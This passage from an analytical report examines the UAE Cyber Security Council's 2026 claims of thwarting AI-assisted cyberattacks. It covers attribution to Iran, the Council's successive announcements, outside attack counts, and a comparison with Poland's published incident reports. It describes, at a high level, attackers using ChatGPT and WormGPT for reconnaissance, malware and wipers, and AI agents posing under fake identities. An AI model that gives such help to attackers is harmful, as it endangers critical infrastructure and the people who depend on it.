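The evidence is weakest for jihadist organisations such as Islamic State, although many readers would take "terrorist groups" to mean them. Al Kuwaiti's examples of extremist activity online concern propaganda and recruitment, not attacks on networks. Lack of skill is now a weaker reason to rule jihadists out, since a single hacktivist with an AI model broke into at least 14 European organisations in the spring of 2026. Jihadists could have done something similar, but no public evidence suggests that they did so in the UAE.

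The figures from 18 February give some reason to consider governments other than Iran's. About two-thirds of the 21 groups came from Asia, and only four came from the Middle East or more than one region. At most four of the groups were Iranian if the Council counted Iran as part of the Middle East, but most could have been if it counted Iran as part of Asia. WAM did not name any countries, so the figures are inconclusive. The Council may also track a group for years without catching it in a particular attack, and distant governments had less obvious reason than Iran to disrupt essential services in the UAE at the time.

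Iran-linked hackers, whether government employees or proxies, are therefore the most plausible suspects, perhaps alongside an unrelated criminal gang. This judgement is based on their record, their motive and the timing. The Council has given no technical details, so nobody outside it can connect these suspects to the attacks it said it had stopped.

### Whom Al Kuwaiti blamed later

Al Kuwaiti was publicly naming Iran by late March, about a month into the war. Ata reported that he accused "hostile actors, including Iran", of using ChatGPT and other AI tools to scout targets, find weaknesses, run phishing campaigns and create malicious software.

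In the spring podcast he was more specific, describing the attackers as a network of over 40 proxy organisations and sympathisers rather than a state acting directly. He also called the dark web one of the most important platforms for "the Iranian side".

By September he was blaming the IRGC for many of the attacks, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). On 18 November he told a police conference in Dubai that attackers had tried to paralyse power stations, desalination plants and other critical infrastructure. He said the Iranians had used wipers, which destroy data instead of holding it for ransom.

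The words for the attackers changed considerably over the year:

| When (2026) | Description of the attackers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | "Terrorist groups" | The Tribune |
| Late March | Hostile actors, including Iran | Ata |
| Spring | Over 40 proxy organisations and sympathisers | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| 16 September | Iran as a "main player", with the IRGC behind many attacks | The National |
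| 18 November | Over 40 cyber groups from more than 20 countries | Khaleej Times |
| 19 November | Over 40 terrorist organisations, with Iran and IRGC-linked networks singled out | Ali |

The number of groups hardly changed between the spring and November, so Al Kuwaiti probably meant the same 40 or so each time. The two November reports give different session titles and may cover different talks. Neither newspaper puts its term for the groups in quotation marks, so the reporters or translators may have chosen "cyber groups" and "terrorist organisations" themselves.

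The reports also differ on where the groups came from. Khaleej Times reported that they originated in more than 20 countries, but in Ali's version they belonged to a network that spanned more than 20. Ali's version could describe a mainly Iranian operation with helpers and rented servers abroad.

If the same groups can be both "proxies" and "terrorist organisations", the "terrorist groups" in the February statement may also have been Iranian proxies. This is weak evidence, because officials may have used the word "terrorist" more freely after months of war.

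Al Kuwaiti's later remarks mainly concern the period after 28 February and do not establish who attacked the UAE before then. Khaleej Times dates the heightened attacks from 28 February to early April. Al Kuwaiti said in November that the networks had been working on their systems "for years", which suggests long preparation, but hackers can prepare for years before they attack a particular country. The war also gave Iran more reason to attack the UAE, and the UAE less reason to avoid accusing Iran.

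The accusations came with little evidence. According to Ali, Al Kuwaiti said that Iranian hackers had kept working while Iran's internet was shut down because they had "autonomous systems", developed over several years. This is possible, but the hackers may simply have been outside Iran, where they would not need an Iranian internet connection. Al Kuwaiti himself had said that the proxy networks operate around the world through cloud services.

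The National noted on 22 February that Iran, like Russia, China and North Korea, denies carrying out state-sponsored cyberattacks. This was a general denial in response to Western accusations, made before Al Kuwaiti began to name Iran.

### Did Iran use ChatGPT against the UAE?

OpenAI has confirmed that Iranian hackers used ChatGPT, but its best-known case did not involve the UAE. In October 2024 it reported that accounts associated with CyberAv3ngers had asked which industrial routers and programmable logic controllers (small computers that run pumps and other machinery) were common in Jordan. They also looked for Jordanian electricity companies and the default passwords of industrial devices. Another Iranian group, Storm-0817, asked for help with malware to steal data from Android phones.

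So Iranian hackers were already using ChatGPT for reconnaissance and malware, two of the purposes Al Kuwaiti mentioned, well over a year before he accused them. But OpenAI concluded that CyberAv3ngers had gained only "limited, incremental capabilities" that they could also have got from ordinary public tools. The report also contradicts Al Kuwaiti's claim on the podcast that AI in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent", unless he was thinking of a much earlier period.

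OpenAI's 2026 disclosures do little to confirm the accusation. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered a report that OpenAI published on 25 February, four days after the Council's statement. The article mentions accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns, both likely Chinese.

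OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian case in October, but it involved propaganda rather than hacking. People posing as American or other Western journalists used ChatGPT to edit articles about the US-Iran conflict and offer them to real news outlets. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles under seven invented names. OpenAI thought the work looked like a hired company's but did not identify who was ultimately behind it.

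None of this disproves Al Kuwaiti's claim. OpenAI publishes only some of the misuse it finds, and it may have shared other cases privately with governments. Hackers can also hide their location or use someone else's account. Besides ChatGPT, Al Kuwaiti also named WormGPT on the podcast. WormGPT is a chatbot marketed to criminals, and OpenAI would have no record of what its users asked.

Recorded Future published the closest match to the attacks Al Kuwaiti described. Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that listed and deleted databases at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. Much like the attacks in his account, this one was destructive and came from a group with probable ties to the Iranian state. But the victim was in the United States, and the attack took place on 11 April, after he had made the accusation. Recorded Future does not name an Emirati victim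 in any of the specific cases in its account of Iranian hacking.

Recorded Future concluded that AI had made Iranian hackers faster without fundamentally changing what they could do. They still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and data-wiping malware. In a January 2026 campaign, hackers used AI to build malware quickly and sent it to Iranian human rights activists. The security company HarfangLab found that AI had not made up for their hasty work and shallow technical knowledge.

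If the attackers in February were Iranian, this assessment is hard to reconcile with the "qualitative shift" the Council described. But Recorded Future drew heavily on earlier reports, including those by Google and Group-IB, so its assessment is not fully independent confirmation of their findings. It also acknowledged that Iran's internet blackouts had left large gaps in what outsiders could see.

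Even modest help from AI could matter in attacks on vital sectors, because attackers may not know the equipment. The security company CloudSEK used an AI agent to repeat CyberAv3ngers' research on American industrial systems and found an additional exposed system. It estimated that an attacker could now get a list of reachable devices with known default passwords in under five minutes.

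## How does the statement compare with the UAE's earlier and later announcements?

The Council made a very similar announcement in February 2024, and it made three more between July and October 2026. Over time it became more specific about the sectors under attack and less specific about the attackers. It published no technical evidence with any of the five announcements. It said only in the 21 February 2026 announcement that the attackers it had stopped had used AI to build their tools.

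### Five announcements

In February 2024, the Council said that national systems had thwarted attacks by "terrorist organisations" on "vital and strategic sectors", according to Gulf News' *UAE foils attempted cyberattacks by terrorist groups, says Cyber Security Council*. It said it had activated emergency systems across the country, identified the organisations and located their attacks. Gulf Today printed the same text and credited it to WAM. The Council did not name the organisations, describe any technique or mention AI. It did not say publicly whether the attackers included LulzSec Muslims, the group it warned organisations about that month.

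The Council therefore claimed to know more about the attackers in 2024 than in February 2026, when it did not say it had identified anyone. It may have known less in 2026, or been more careful while Iran and the United States were negotiating. The 2024 announcement also does little to help judge the "qualitative shift" of 2026, because the Council had not described the earlier attackers' methods.

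On 3 July 2026 the Council said it had thwarted a series of attacks on the financial sector, according to Aletihad's *UAE national cybersecurity system successfully counters cyberattacks targeting financial sector* (2026). The attackers had tried to use phishing, malicious software and security flaws. The Council said containing the attacks had limited their impact, which suggests they had some effect. It mentioned AI only as a general trend, saying attackers increasingly used it to develop more advanced techniques.

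The August announcement concerned aviation, energy and education. In Aletihad's *UAE Cybersecurity Council thwarts advanced attacks targeting vital sectors* (2026), the Council described attempts to break into systems, access accounts and operational data, and exploit users to gain entry. It said its teams had contained the intrusion attempts before the attackers could achieve their aims, and had tracked the indicators of compromise. The Council did not publish those indicators, which would have let outsiders check part of its account. Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026) reports that the Council sends over 200 threat bulletins a day to government bodies and companies, so it may have shared the indicators privately.

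In October the Council announced a total of about 750,000 attempted attacks, mainly on energy and education. Khaleej Times reported that they included remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

| Announced | Sectors | Techniques | Role of AI | Culprit | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | "Vital and strategic sectors" | Not given | Not mentioned | "Terrorist organisations", said to be identified | None |
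| 21 February 2026 | "Vital sectors" | Intrusion, ransomware, phishing | Attackers used it to develop tools | "Terrorist groups" | None |
| 3 July 2026 | Finance | Phishing, security flaws, malicious software | A general trend among attackers | Not given | None |
| 10 August 2026 | Aviation, energy, education | Intrusion, targeted phishing | Not mentioned | Not given | None |
| 20 October 2026 | Mainly energy and education | Remote code execution, denial of service, phishing | Some attacks used it | Not given | A total, but no technical evidence |

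The Council did not name a victim or give the date of an attack in any of these announcements. Its later claims are a little easier to test because it named the sectors, so a reporter can ask the country's few airlines and power companies whether they noticed an attack.

The UAE stopped using the word "terrorist" in its announcements after February 2026. Al Kuwaiti had publicly blamed Iran since March, so the Council no longer had much reason to be discreet, but it blamed nobody in July, August or October. The attackers in July may have been criminals who wanted money from banks.

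The Council described AI as a background trend in July and as one item in a list in October, though the Council might have been expected to return to AI-built tools if they had marked a turning point. On 5 December, WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council to showcase national cyber readiness at GITEX Global* (2026) presented the Council's plans for a Dubai technology fair and reported no new attack.

### What changed when the war began

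The Council made its February statement a week before the war, but some people soon described it as part of the conflict. *Multilayered defence shields UAE as cyber attacks rise amid regional tensions* (Alzeyoudi, 2026) reports that in late March a security adviser, Mohammad Ali Alawadi, placed the statement at about the time fighting broke out. Most of what officials have since revealed about attacks on essential services concerns the period after 28 February.

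Al Kuwaiti has said that attacks were heaviest from that day until early April. In November, according to Khaleej Times, he said the targets had included energy facilities, desalination plants, the Barakah nuclear power plant and the national systems behind electricity, water, health care and the media. He was describing attempts, which for a nuclear plant could range from a phishing email sent to an office worker to an intrusion into the equipment that runs the reactors. He did not say which he meant.

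He was a little more specific about wipers, saying attackers had tried several types against electricity, water, desalination, education and health care, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الهجمات السيبرانية على الإمارات ترتبط بـ 40 تنظيماً إرهابياً* (2026). The Council had mentioned ransomware in February but not wipers, so this may be a real change in the attackers' methods.

After those attacks failed, Al Kuwaiti said, the attackers turned to the public. They tried to hack cameras in homes, on farms and in cars, and posted some of the recordings on social media to suggest that they had broken into much more. If the recordings were genuine, some of these attempts must have succeeded. Travellers at airports also received false information meant to make them send money or change their bookings.

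Officials have given different accounts of which sectors suffered most. On 1 April, Al Kuwaiti showed a slide that put government administration first and also listed e-commerce, event services, construction, luxury goods and jewellery, and oil and gas, according to Khaleej Times. In September, he told Dubai Eye 103.8 (2026) that attackers had targeted energy most, followed by government and finance.

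The April list resembles the sectors in Al Kuwaiti's February breakdown of 128 incidents, which also included builders and jewellers. Like that breakdown, the list may have come largely from hackers' public posts, while the September ranking may reflect attempts on the national network or a judgement of how serious the attacks were. He may also have been reluctant to discuss power stations during a war.

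### What outsiders counted

Several security companies measured hacking in the region during the first weeks of the war. They agree that it increased sharply, but they counted different things.

Radware's *Retaliatory Hacktivist DDoS Activity Following Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion* (2026) counts the denial-of-service attacks that hacktivists claimed on Telegram from 28 February to 2 March. Radware left out claims of defacements and data breaches, which hackers often use for disinformation. To confirm each target and time, its analysts compared the claims with reports from Check-Host.net, a service that tests whether a website responds. Even a failed test did not prove that an attack had caused damage, so Radware treated the claims only as evidence of what the groups wanted to hit.

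Radware found 107 claims of attacks on organisations in eight Middle Eastern countries. Kuwait, Israel and Jordan accounted for over three-quarters of them, and the UAE for 7.5 per cent, or eight claims in three days. The first claim against any country came within nine hours of the first strikes on Iran, and a group called DieNet was targeting Emirati sites later that day. Al Kuwaiti's figure of hundreds of thousands of attacks a day is far higher, but it also includes routine breach attempts that nobody claims on Telegram.

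Other companies have repeated Radware's count, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Radware counted 149 claims against 110 organisations in 16 countries worldwide over the three days. The internet company Cloudflare gives the same figures and credits them to unnamed security researchers, while StormWall's *DDoS Threat Landscape in MENA* rounds the claims to 150.

StormWall, which sells DDoS protection, also counted attacks on its own clients. They were eight times as frequent between 1 and 20 March as in the same period a month earlier, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DDoS Attacks Jumped 8x in March, GCC Nations Among Key Targets* (2026). The UAE's share was 21 per cent, behind only Israel's. This method includes attacks that nobody claimed publicly, but the national shares depend on where StormWall has customers. Kuwait, first in Radware's count, was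 not among StormWall's top three.

StormWall reports that attacks in early March took down many targeted websites in the region for several minutes to several hours. The targets included airport websites in the UAE. Flights can continue when an airport's website is down, so such an outage is far less serious than one at a power station.

The hackers' claims changed as the war went on. In early March, Cypherleak, a security company based in the UAE, estimated from Telegram posts that about 90 per cent of the activity was denial of service and 10 per cent was claimed intrusions. By April, denial of service was only a small part of the activity it saw, and claims of data breaches and lasting access to networks had become more common, according to The National. These claims are harder to check, so the hackers' boasts may have changed more than their attacks. The largest increase Cypherleak reported,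 from 55 to about 872 in Saudi Arabia, was in posts about hacking rather than in attacks.

Part of the growth in denial-of-service attacks that people now associate with the war began at least two months before it. The network-security company Netscout recorded 3,477 of these attacks on Emirati organisations in the first half of 2025 and 10,303 in the second, or about 56 a day, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE DDoS attacks triple in H2 2025 as campaigns grow longer* (2026). Their average length rose from 27 minutes to about 12 hours.

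None of these counts tests Al Kuwaiti's most serious claims. Outsiders can see when a website goes down, but not when a utility stops data-wiping malware inside its own network.

### Hacked cameras

The best independent support for Al Kuwaiti's account comes from Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), which describes a sudden increase from 28 February in attempts to break into internet-connected cameras in the UAE, Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and elsewhere. Check Point had been monitoring rented servers and commercial VPN services (which hide a user's location) that it believed several Iranian groups were using.

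The attackers looked for cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese manufacturers, that still had one or more of five known flaws. The manufacturers had already issued patches for all five. Attackers could find vulnerable cameras with ordinary scanning software. Check Point reported no sign of AI in the operation and did not say how many cameras the attackers got into.

Al Kuwaiti said the attackers wanted to frighten people by publishing the recordings, whereas Check Point thought Iran was using cameras to see where its missiles landed and perhaps, in some cases, to prepare strikes. The countries where Check Point saw the scanning had also come under missile attack. Iran could have done both, or military hackers may have used the cameras for surveillance and hacktivists for publicity.

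### Drones against data centres

The clearest disruption of digital services in the Gulf came from drones. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. *From missiles to malware* (Hancock, 2026) reported that all three went offline and that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Amazon moved its customers' work to data centres elsewhere and warned that repairs would take a long time.

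These strikes make it harder to tell what hackers achieved. On 1 April Al Kuwaiti said that some sectors, particularly financial services, had been able to recover within 24 hours. He was speaking about cyberattacks, but drone strikes may have been the reason customers could not pay by card in early March.

Physical attacks were also much easier to confirm. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, found that over 70 per cent of Iran's attacks on critical infrastructure in the Gulf caused damage or fire at the intended target. No comparable figure exists for hacking.

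### From AI-built tools to AI agents

Officials made broader claims about AI as the year went on. In February the Council said that attackers had used AI to develop tools, and by the end of March Al Kuwaiti was naming ChatGPT and WormGPT. But on 1 April he told a conference that attackers' methods had changed only slightly since before the war, according to Khaleej Times. That is hard to reconcile with the "qualitative shift" claimed on 21 February. Dating the shift to before the war doesn't resolve the conflict, because he listed the use of AI among the wartime changes.

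In June Al Kuwaiti said that attackers were using AI to steal and wipe data as well as for phishing, and that he had seen such operations "almost daily in recent months". Khaleej Times' *AI being used to diversify attacks beyond phishing and email* (2026) reports no example, and Al Kuwaiti did not explain what AI had contributed. A model could write the wiper or help the attacker get into the network, or an agent that already had access could issue the commands to delete files. But a wiper needs no AI, and simple ones are not hard to write.

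By November he was describing AI agents that tried to break into organisations, some using fake digital identities. According to Emarat Al Youm, he said these identities made it harder to work out who was behind an attack. He did not define them, but an agent might, for instance, open email and cloud accounts under invented names or pose as an employee who needs a new password. He also said that attackers had used AI to create viruses and find previously unknown flaws, and that AI had become "the attacker, the adviser, the operator and the designer", in Ali's translation.

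On 3 February, Al Kuwaiti, the Council's head, had already spoken of attackers using AI agents. The Council's statement 18 days later was more modest. The order of the public claims, which seems to show a steady progression from tools to agents, is therefore a poor guide to when attackers in the UAE began using each technique.

Officials have not published a case to support any of these claims. They have not identified an organisation that an AI agent attacked, released a sample of AI-written malware or described how they recognised a fabricated identity. The claims are plausible because Google and Anthropic had documented AI-assisted searches for security flaws and attacks by AI agents elsewhere before November. But an official could have made the same claims after reading those companies' reports, without having seen anything similar in the UAE.

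Help AG, the security arm of the Emirati telecoms operator e&, said that AI had let attackers complete attacks 65 per cent faster in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hancock. Some attackers did damage less than 40 hours after getting in. Help AG sells protection against such attacks, and speed alone is weak evidence that attackers used AI.

Al Kuwaiti's explanation of how Iran kept attacking during its internet shutdown also changed. He first told Dubai Eye 103.8 that Iran had relied on affiliates and on infrastructure built beforehand. Two months later, he credited "autonomous systems".

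Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, used internet scans, routing records and test connections from five locations to date the shutdown from 1 March to 26 May. They found that most Iranian networks still appeared in the internet's routing tables, but equipment in Iran discarded their traffic.

The September explanation does not require AI, since rented servers abroad could keep running scripts on a schedule. Check Point traced camera scans to VPN services and rented servers, which shows that Iranian hackers had such infrastructure when the war began. Al Kuwaiti may have used "autonomous systems" to mean servers running scheduled scripts.

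### What the UAE built afterwards

The UAE already had its national operations centre, and on 16 March the Council ran exercises to test how ready government bodies were. Later in the year it announced new projects with technology companies, though several are still only plans.

The best known is the UAE Cyber Factory, which the Council launched in May with the Emirati security company CPX Holding. It is meant to develop AI that predicts, detects and responds to attacks, and to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. An official review of the year, Emirates 24/7's *UAE advances proactive cyber defences, homegrown national capabilities* (2026), describes these aims but gives no results.

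| Project | Announced in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Factory, with CPX | May | Launched |
| Security centre in Abu Dhabi, with Dell | During the Make it in the Emirates fair | Launch announced |
| AI model that analyses code and incidents, with Open Innovation AI | September | Launched |
| V7, an AI model that detects malicious files | September | Unveiled, with no users named |
| Protection of industrial control systems, with Siemens Energy | 17 November | Intention to explore cooperation |
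| Centre of excellence, with Check Point | November | Intention, with scope and timing undecided |

The Siemens Energy agreement covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and pumps. According to WAM (2026), the two sides may set up a national laboratory where engineers could test security products and rehearse attacks. Power and water plants depend on this equipment, and Al Kuwaiti says attackers targeted both during the war. Yet almost nine months after the February statement, the two sides had only agreed to explore cooperation on this part of the new programme. The Council planned to sign further memoranda at the technology fair on 7–11 December.

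New AI models will not help much if organisations leave old flaws unfixed. Alzeyoudi cites a 2025 report on the UAE's cybersecurity that found over 223,800 potentially exposed assets hosted in the country. Half of the critical vulnerabilities had gone unaddressed for more than five years.

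## Were the attacks stopped, and how could anyone check?

The Council said national defences had "successfully thwarted" the attacks it announced on 21 February. "Thwarted" could accurately describe both a phishing email that a filter deleted and ransomware that responders halted after it had locked dozens of computers. The Council did not say which had happened, and it published nothing that would let outsiders work it out.

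### What "thwarted" can mean

Suppose hackers want to shut down a water company that has 2,000 computers. They plan to steal a password by phishing, enter the network, find the important servers and run ransomware. The company's defenders can stop them at any step, and the damage depends on how early they do it.

| How far the attack gets | What the company has lost | What an official could truthfully say |
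|---|---|---|
| A mail filter deletes the phishing messages | Nothing | The phishing campaign failed |
| An employee gives away a password, but the company cancels it before anyone uses it | One password | No intruder entered the network |
| Analysts find an intruder after two weeks and shut them out | Perhaps a map of the network and copies of files | Defenders contained the intrusion before the attackers reached their goal |
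| Security software halts the ransomware after it has locked 40 computers | Some files and several days of work | Defenders stopped the ransomware |
| The ransomware shuts down billing for two days, but the pumps keep running | Two days of billing and perhaps customers' data | The water supply continued without interruption |

An official could call all five outcomes a success, because the attackers never cut off the water. Customers whose data had leaked might disagree.

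Something close to the fourth outcome happened in Poland on 29 December 2025, less than two months before the Council's statement. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes an attack on a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers spread a wiper through the plant's network, and the antivirus software did not detect it. A second security program had put decoy files on the computers and stopped the wiper when those files began to change. By then the wiper had started running on more than 100 machines.

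CERT Polska wrote that the program had blocked the attack. That is accurate for the wiper, but on the same day the attackers used another method to overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server. Intruders had been in the network as early as March 2025, and in July they copied the database that held user accounts and hashed passwords. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the attack at the end of the year.

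The Council referred to "attempts" to infiltrate networks and deploy ransomware, so it was probably not describing an organisation with most of its computers locked. But attackers usually have to be inside a network before they can deploy ransomware, so if analysts saw a real attempt to deploy it, at least one attacker had probably got in, unless the ransomware was attached to an email that a filter caught.

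The statement, as printed by Aletihad, also said that the national system uses foreign expertise to "accelerate recovery". Recovery implies some damage, but this sentence describes the defences in general and may not refer to these attacks. In August the Council used "thwarted" for intrusion attempts that it said its teams had contained before the attackers achieved their aims. That description could match the third row of the table as easily as the first.

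### The defences in February 2026

The UAE had defences that could plausibly have stopped such attacks. The National Security Operations Centre collects alerts from around the country and shares what it learns with other centres in real time, according to Al Kuwaiti's 18 February interview in Aletihad.

Sharing helps because attackers often reuse their tools. If a bank's analysts discover a fake login page, the national centre can send the page's address to ministries and power companies, which can block it before their own employees receive the link. But the centre may never find out about an attack on a private company that has no connection to it or doesn't report the intrusion.

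The 26 February bulletin from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, shows some of this sharing. Four of its 15 entries list the Council as their source. Three cover flaws in Dell, Mozilla and Google products, and the fourth covers Operation Olalampo, for which ADGM attached indicators of compromise.

The government also had a national cybersecurity strategy for 2025 to 2031, approved in February 2025, which Al Kuwaiti called a comprehensive roadmap. Federal information assurance standards set out security measures for government bodies and operators of critical systems. In the spring he also credited "zero-trust" security, according to SC Media's *Iran-linked actors using ChatGPT for cyber ops*. A zero-trust network checks every user and device each time they request access, even if they are already inside. This should make it harder for an intruder with one stolen password to reach important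 servers.

All this makes it believable that the UAE stopped some attacks in February, as competent defenders do every day. It is weak evidence about these particular attacks, because a country can have a strategy and an operations centre for years and still miss an intruder. The Polish heat plant also had modern security software, but intruders still copied its password database months before the wiper ran.

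### Wipers that reached backup servers

Al Kuwaiti later said that private institutions had faced complex, AI-driven wiper attacks "that managed to reach even their backup servers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He was speaking on the podcast where he accused attackers of using ChatGPT and WormGPT.

Al Kuwaiti did not say whether the wipers had also destroyed the backups, which would have left the victims unable to restore their files. A wiper that reaches a backup server may not destroy every backup, for example because the company keeps another copy offline.

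Khaleej Times reported the podcast on 1 April, so he made the remark no later than about a month into the war. He didn't say when the attacks happened. They most likely happened during the war, because the same article lists wipers among the attacks since the escalation began. But "we have seen instances" could also refer to earlier cases, and he didn't say that the institutions were in the UAE.

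The Council's first wartime warning about wipers suggests the same conclusion. WAM's *Cybersecurity Council warns of rising threat from ‘wiper malware’* (2026), dated 13 March, advised organisations to keep isolated backups and test them regularly, because recovery could otherwise be especially difficult. The Council did not mention a victim, so it may have been reacting to attacks it had just seen or giving sensible advice at the start of a war.

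The podcast remark therefore does not disprove the February claim, which was about other attacks and probably an earlier period. The remark is much harder to reconcile with Al Kuwaiti's statement in the same Khaleej Times article that the country's cyberspace was "100 per cent secure".

In September he described what he called one of the most dangerous attacks. According to Emarat Al Youm, the attackers had tried to destroy data at major private-sector infrastructure that supports the government. He said defenders had repelled the attack completely and protected the data, but again gave no name or date. This may have been one of the cases he had mentioned on the podcast. If so, he called an attack completely repelled even though it had reached the backup servers. If not, the outcome of the earlier cases is still unknown.

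### What would let outsiders check

Some successful attacks become public even if the government does not disclose them. A hospital may have to turn patients away, stolen records may appear for sale, or a ransomware gang may name its victim. Such signs could disprove the claim that the Council stopped every attack, but their absence would not prove it, because there would also be no signs if the attacks had never been serious.

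Even a known victim would be difficult to connect with the statement, because the Council gave no dates, sectors or names. The Nova gang announced its attack on Dubai Air Wing in January, and Al Kuwaiti's list of 128 incidents includes dozens of leaks and breaches, but nobody can tell whether any of these were among the attacks the Council said it had stopped. The Council could deny the connection in each case, and an outsider could not disprove it.

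Better evidence would have to come from the Council, a victim or a partner who helped. Different kinds of evidence would settle different parts of the claim:

| Evidence | What others could do with it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Search their own records for the same attackers | Whether the attack failed |
| A malware sample | Test what it does and look for signs of AI-written code | Whether it ever ran on a victim's computers |
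| A timeline | Compare it with outages, leaks and known campaigns | Whether the Council dated the events correctly |
| A named victim | Question its staff, customers and suppliers | Whether the victim is playing down the damage |
| Confirmation by a foreign agency or security firm | Rely on someone who has seen the evidence | Whether that partner is independent enough |

Indicators and samples would mainly show that the attackers existed and how they worked. Checking that defenders stopped them requires access to the victim's network, or at least records from it. A security firm could examine those records and publish its findings without naming the client.

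The UAE's foreign partners might also be able to check whether the attacks were stopped. Al Kuwaiti said on 18 February that the country exchanges threat intelligence with other governments under agreements. Greig noted that the US Treasury signed a deal with the Council in 2023 to cooperate more closely on cybersecurity. But a reporter would not know which partner to ask about these attacks.

### The bulletin of 26 February

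Five days after the statement, ADGM published a 28-page bulletin for the financial firms it regulates. The bulletin doesn't mention the attacks, though it would have been a natural place for more detail about them.

The omission is a little surprising, because the summary opens with "AI enabled intrusions" and the entries include the FortiGate attacker, a deepfake video call that North Korean hackers used against a financial technology company, and malware that hides its traffic behind AI chatbots. ADGM also covered a breach of France's national bank account registry. Yet it counted no hacking groups that were active in the UAE and Middle East and affecting the financial sector.

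ADGM rated the week "guarded" overall, which it defines as a slight increase in malicious activity, possibly with low-level campaigns or hackers scouting for targets. Its highest level, "severe", includes destructive malware that affects critical infrastructure.

But ADGM does not seem to apply its definitions strictly. The next level up, "elevated", covers active exploitation of known flaws, and the same bulletin reports that attackers were exploiting serious flaws in Dell and Ivanti products. By those definitions, the rating should have been higher even without the attacks the Council reported, so the lower rating is weak evidence that nothing more serious had happened.

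The bulletin may also have left the attacks out for ordinary reasons. It lists what security teams should patch, block or look for, and the Council's public statement contained nothing they could act on. The Council could also have shared the details privately, in which case they would not appear in a public document. ADGM marked the bulletin "clear", meaning anyone may pass it on. Security teams use stricter markings for information that must stay within one organisation or even one meeting.

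The bulletin therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the Council. It does show that the Council was willing to distribute technical warnings about an Iranian campaign that week, at least when a private company had already published the findings.

### What Poland disclosed

The Polish attacks are a useful comparison because they also hit energy companies and probably involved AI-written code. The Polish government's early account was also reassuring. On 15 January 2026, its *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the country had "successfully defended itself", with no blackout or other negative consequences. Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups directly linked to Russian intelligence.

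Two days earlier, his digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had said that Poland came "very close to a blackout", according to InCyber's *Poland hit by cyberattack on its power grid attributed to Russia* (2026). Two members of the same government thus described the attack differently, one as a solid success and the other as a narrow escape. If they had published nothing else, the public would have had only these two statements to judge by.

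CERT Polska published its report on 30 January, a month after the attacks. It confirmed that electricity generation had continued, but described damage that the first announcement had left out. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers had disabled equipment that lets grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely. At some sites, they had installed corrupted software that made the controllers restart endlessly.

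The report was also less alarming than the minister's account. The intruders could have interrupted generation at the farms, but CERT Polska found that losing all of them would not have destabilised the national grid at that time. That finding does not show how close the large heat plant came to failing, which may have been what Gawkowski meant.

CERT Polska's report explains how the attackers got in. Every farm had a firewall that accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, and many devices behind it still had their default passwords. The report lists when the attackers created some of the files, the addresses of servers they used and the fingerprints of their malware. CERT Polska also released the samples it had recovered so that other analysts could repeat its work.

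Other organisations could then confirm or dispute parts of the account. Two manufacturers of the damaged equipment, Hitachi Energy and Mikronika, independently confirmed how the attackers had disabled it. CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group called Static Tundra, mainly because of the servers involved. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. The disagreement makes the culprit less certain, but readers can see what each side based its judgement on.

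CERT Polska's account differs from the Council's especially in its treatment of AI. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company with a second wiper, which CERT Polska named LazyWiper. CERT Polska's analysts thought a language model had probably written the part that overwrites files, because its coding style differed from the rest and some comments made no sense. The method seemed designed to save time but was slower than overwriting whole files. CERT Polska published the code, so other programmers can examine it.

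CERT Polska did all this without naming the heat plant, the manufacturer or any of the farms.

CERT Polska's January account was incomplete. In August, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Hackers had shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff restored them quickly enough that customers kept their heat and electricity.

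The plant's managers mistook this attack for a contractor's error because maintenance was under way, and they reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The hackers had destroyed or reset the devices they used, and staff had unknowingly erased more evidence when they reset the plant's controllers to restart it. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the hackers' route only because one router ran older software that kept its logs after a reset.

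CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a short announcement of these findings, called the event previously undisclosed. That may not be quite right, because the government's text of 15 January had mentioned attacks on two heat and power plants. If the second plant was this one, the public learned in January that it had been attacked, but not that the attack had stopped a turbine.

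The second plant is relevant to the UAE's statement because it shows that officials can be wrong about a success without lying. The Council announced that it had stopped the attacks, but it could only have known about those that somebody had recognised and reported. An attacker may also have entered another organisation and gone unnoticed on 21 February. A published timeline would at least have let companies check whether any unexplained failures of their own happened on the same days.

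The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Council. Poland had wrecked equipment to examine, whereas an attack stopped at the mail filter leaves little to write about. CERT Polska also needed a month for its first report, and the Council was dealing with a war within a week of its statement. Still, the Council chose to announce a "qualitative shift", and such a claim needs more support than a routine report of blocked emails would.

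### The case for secrecy and the case against it

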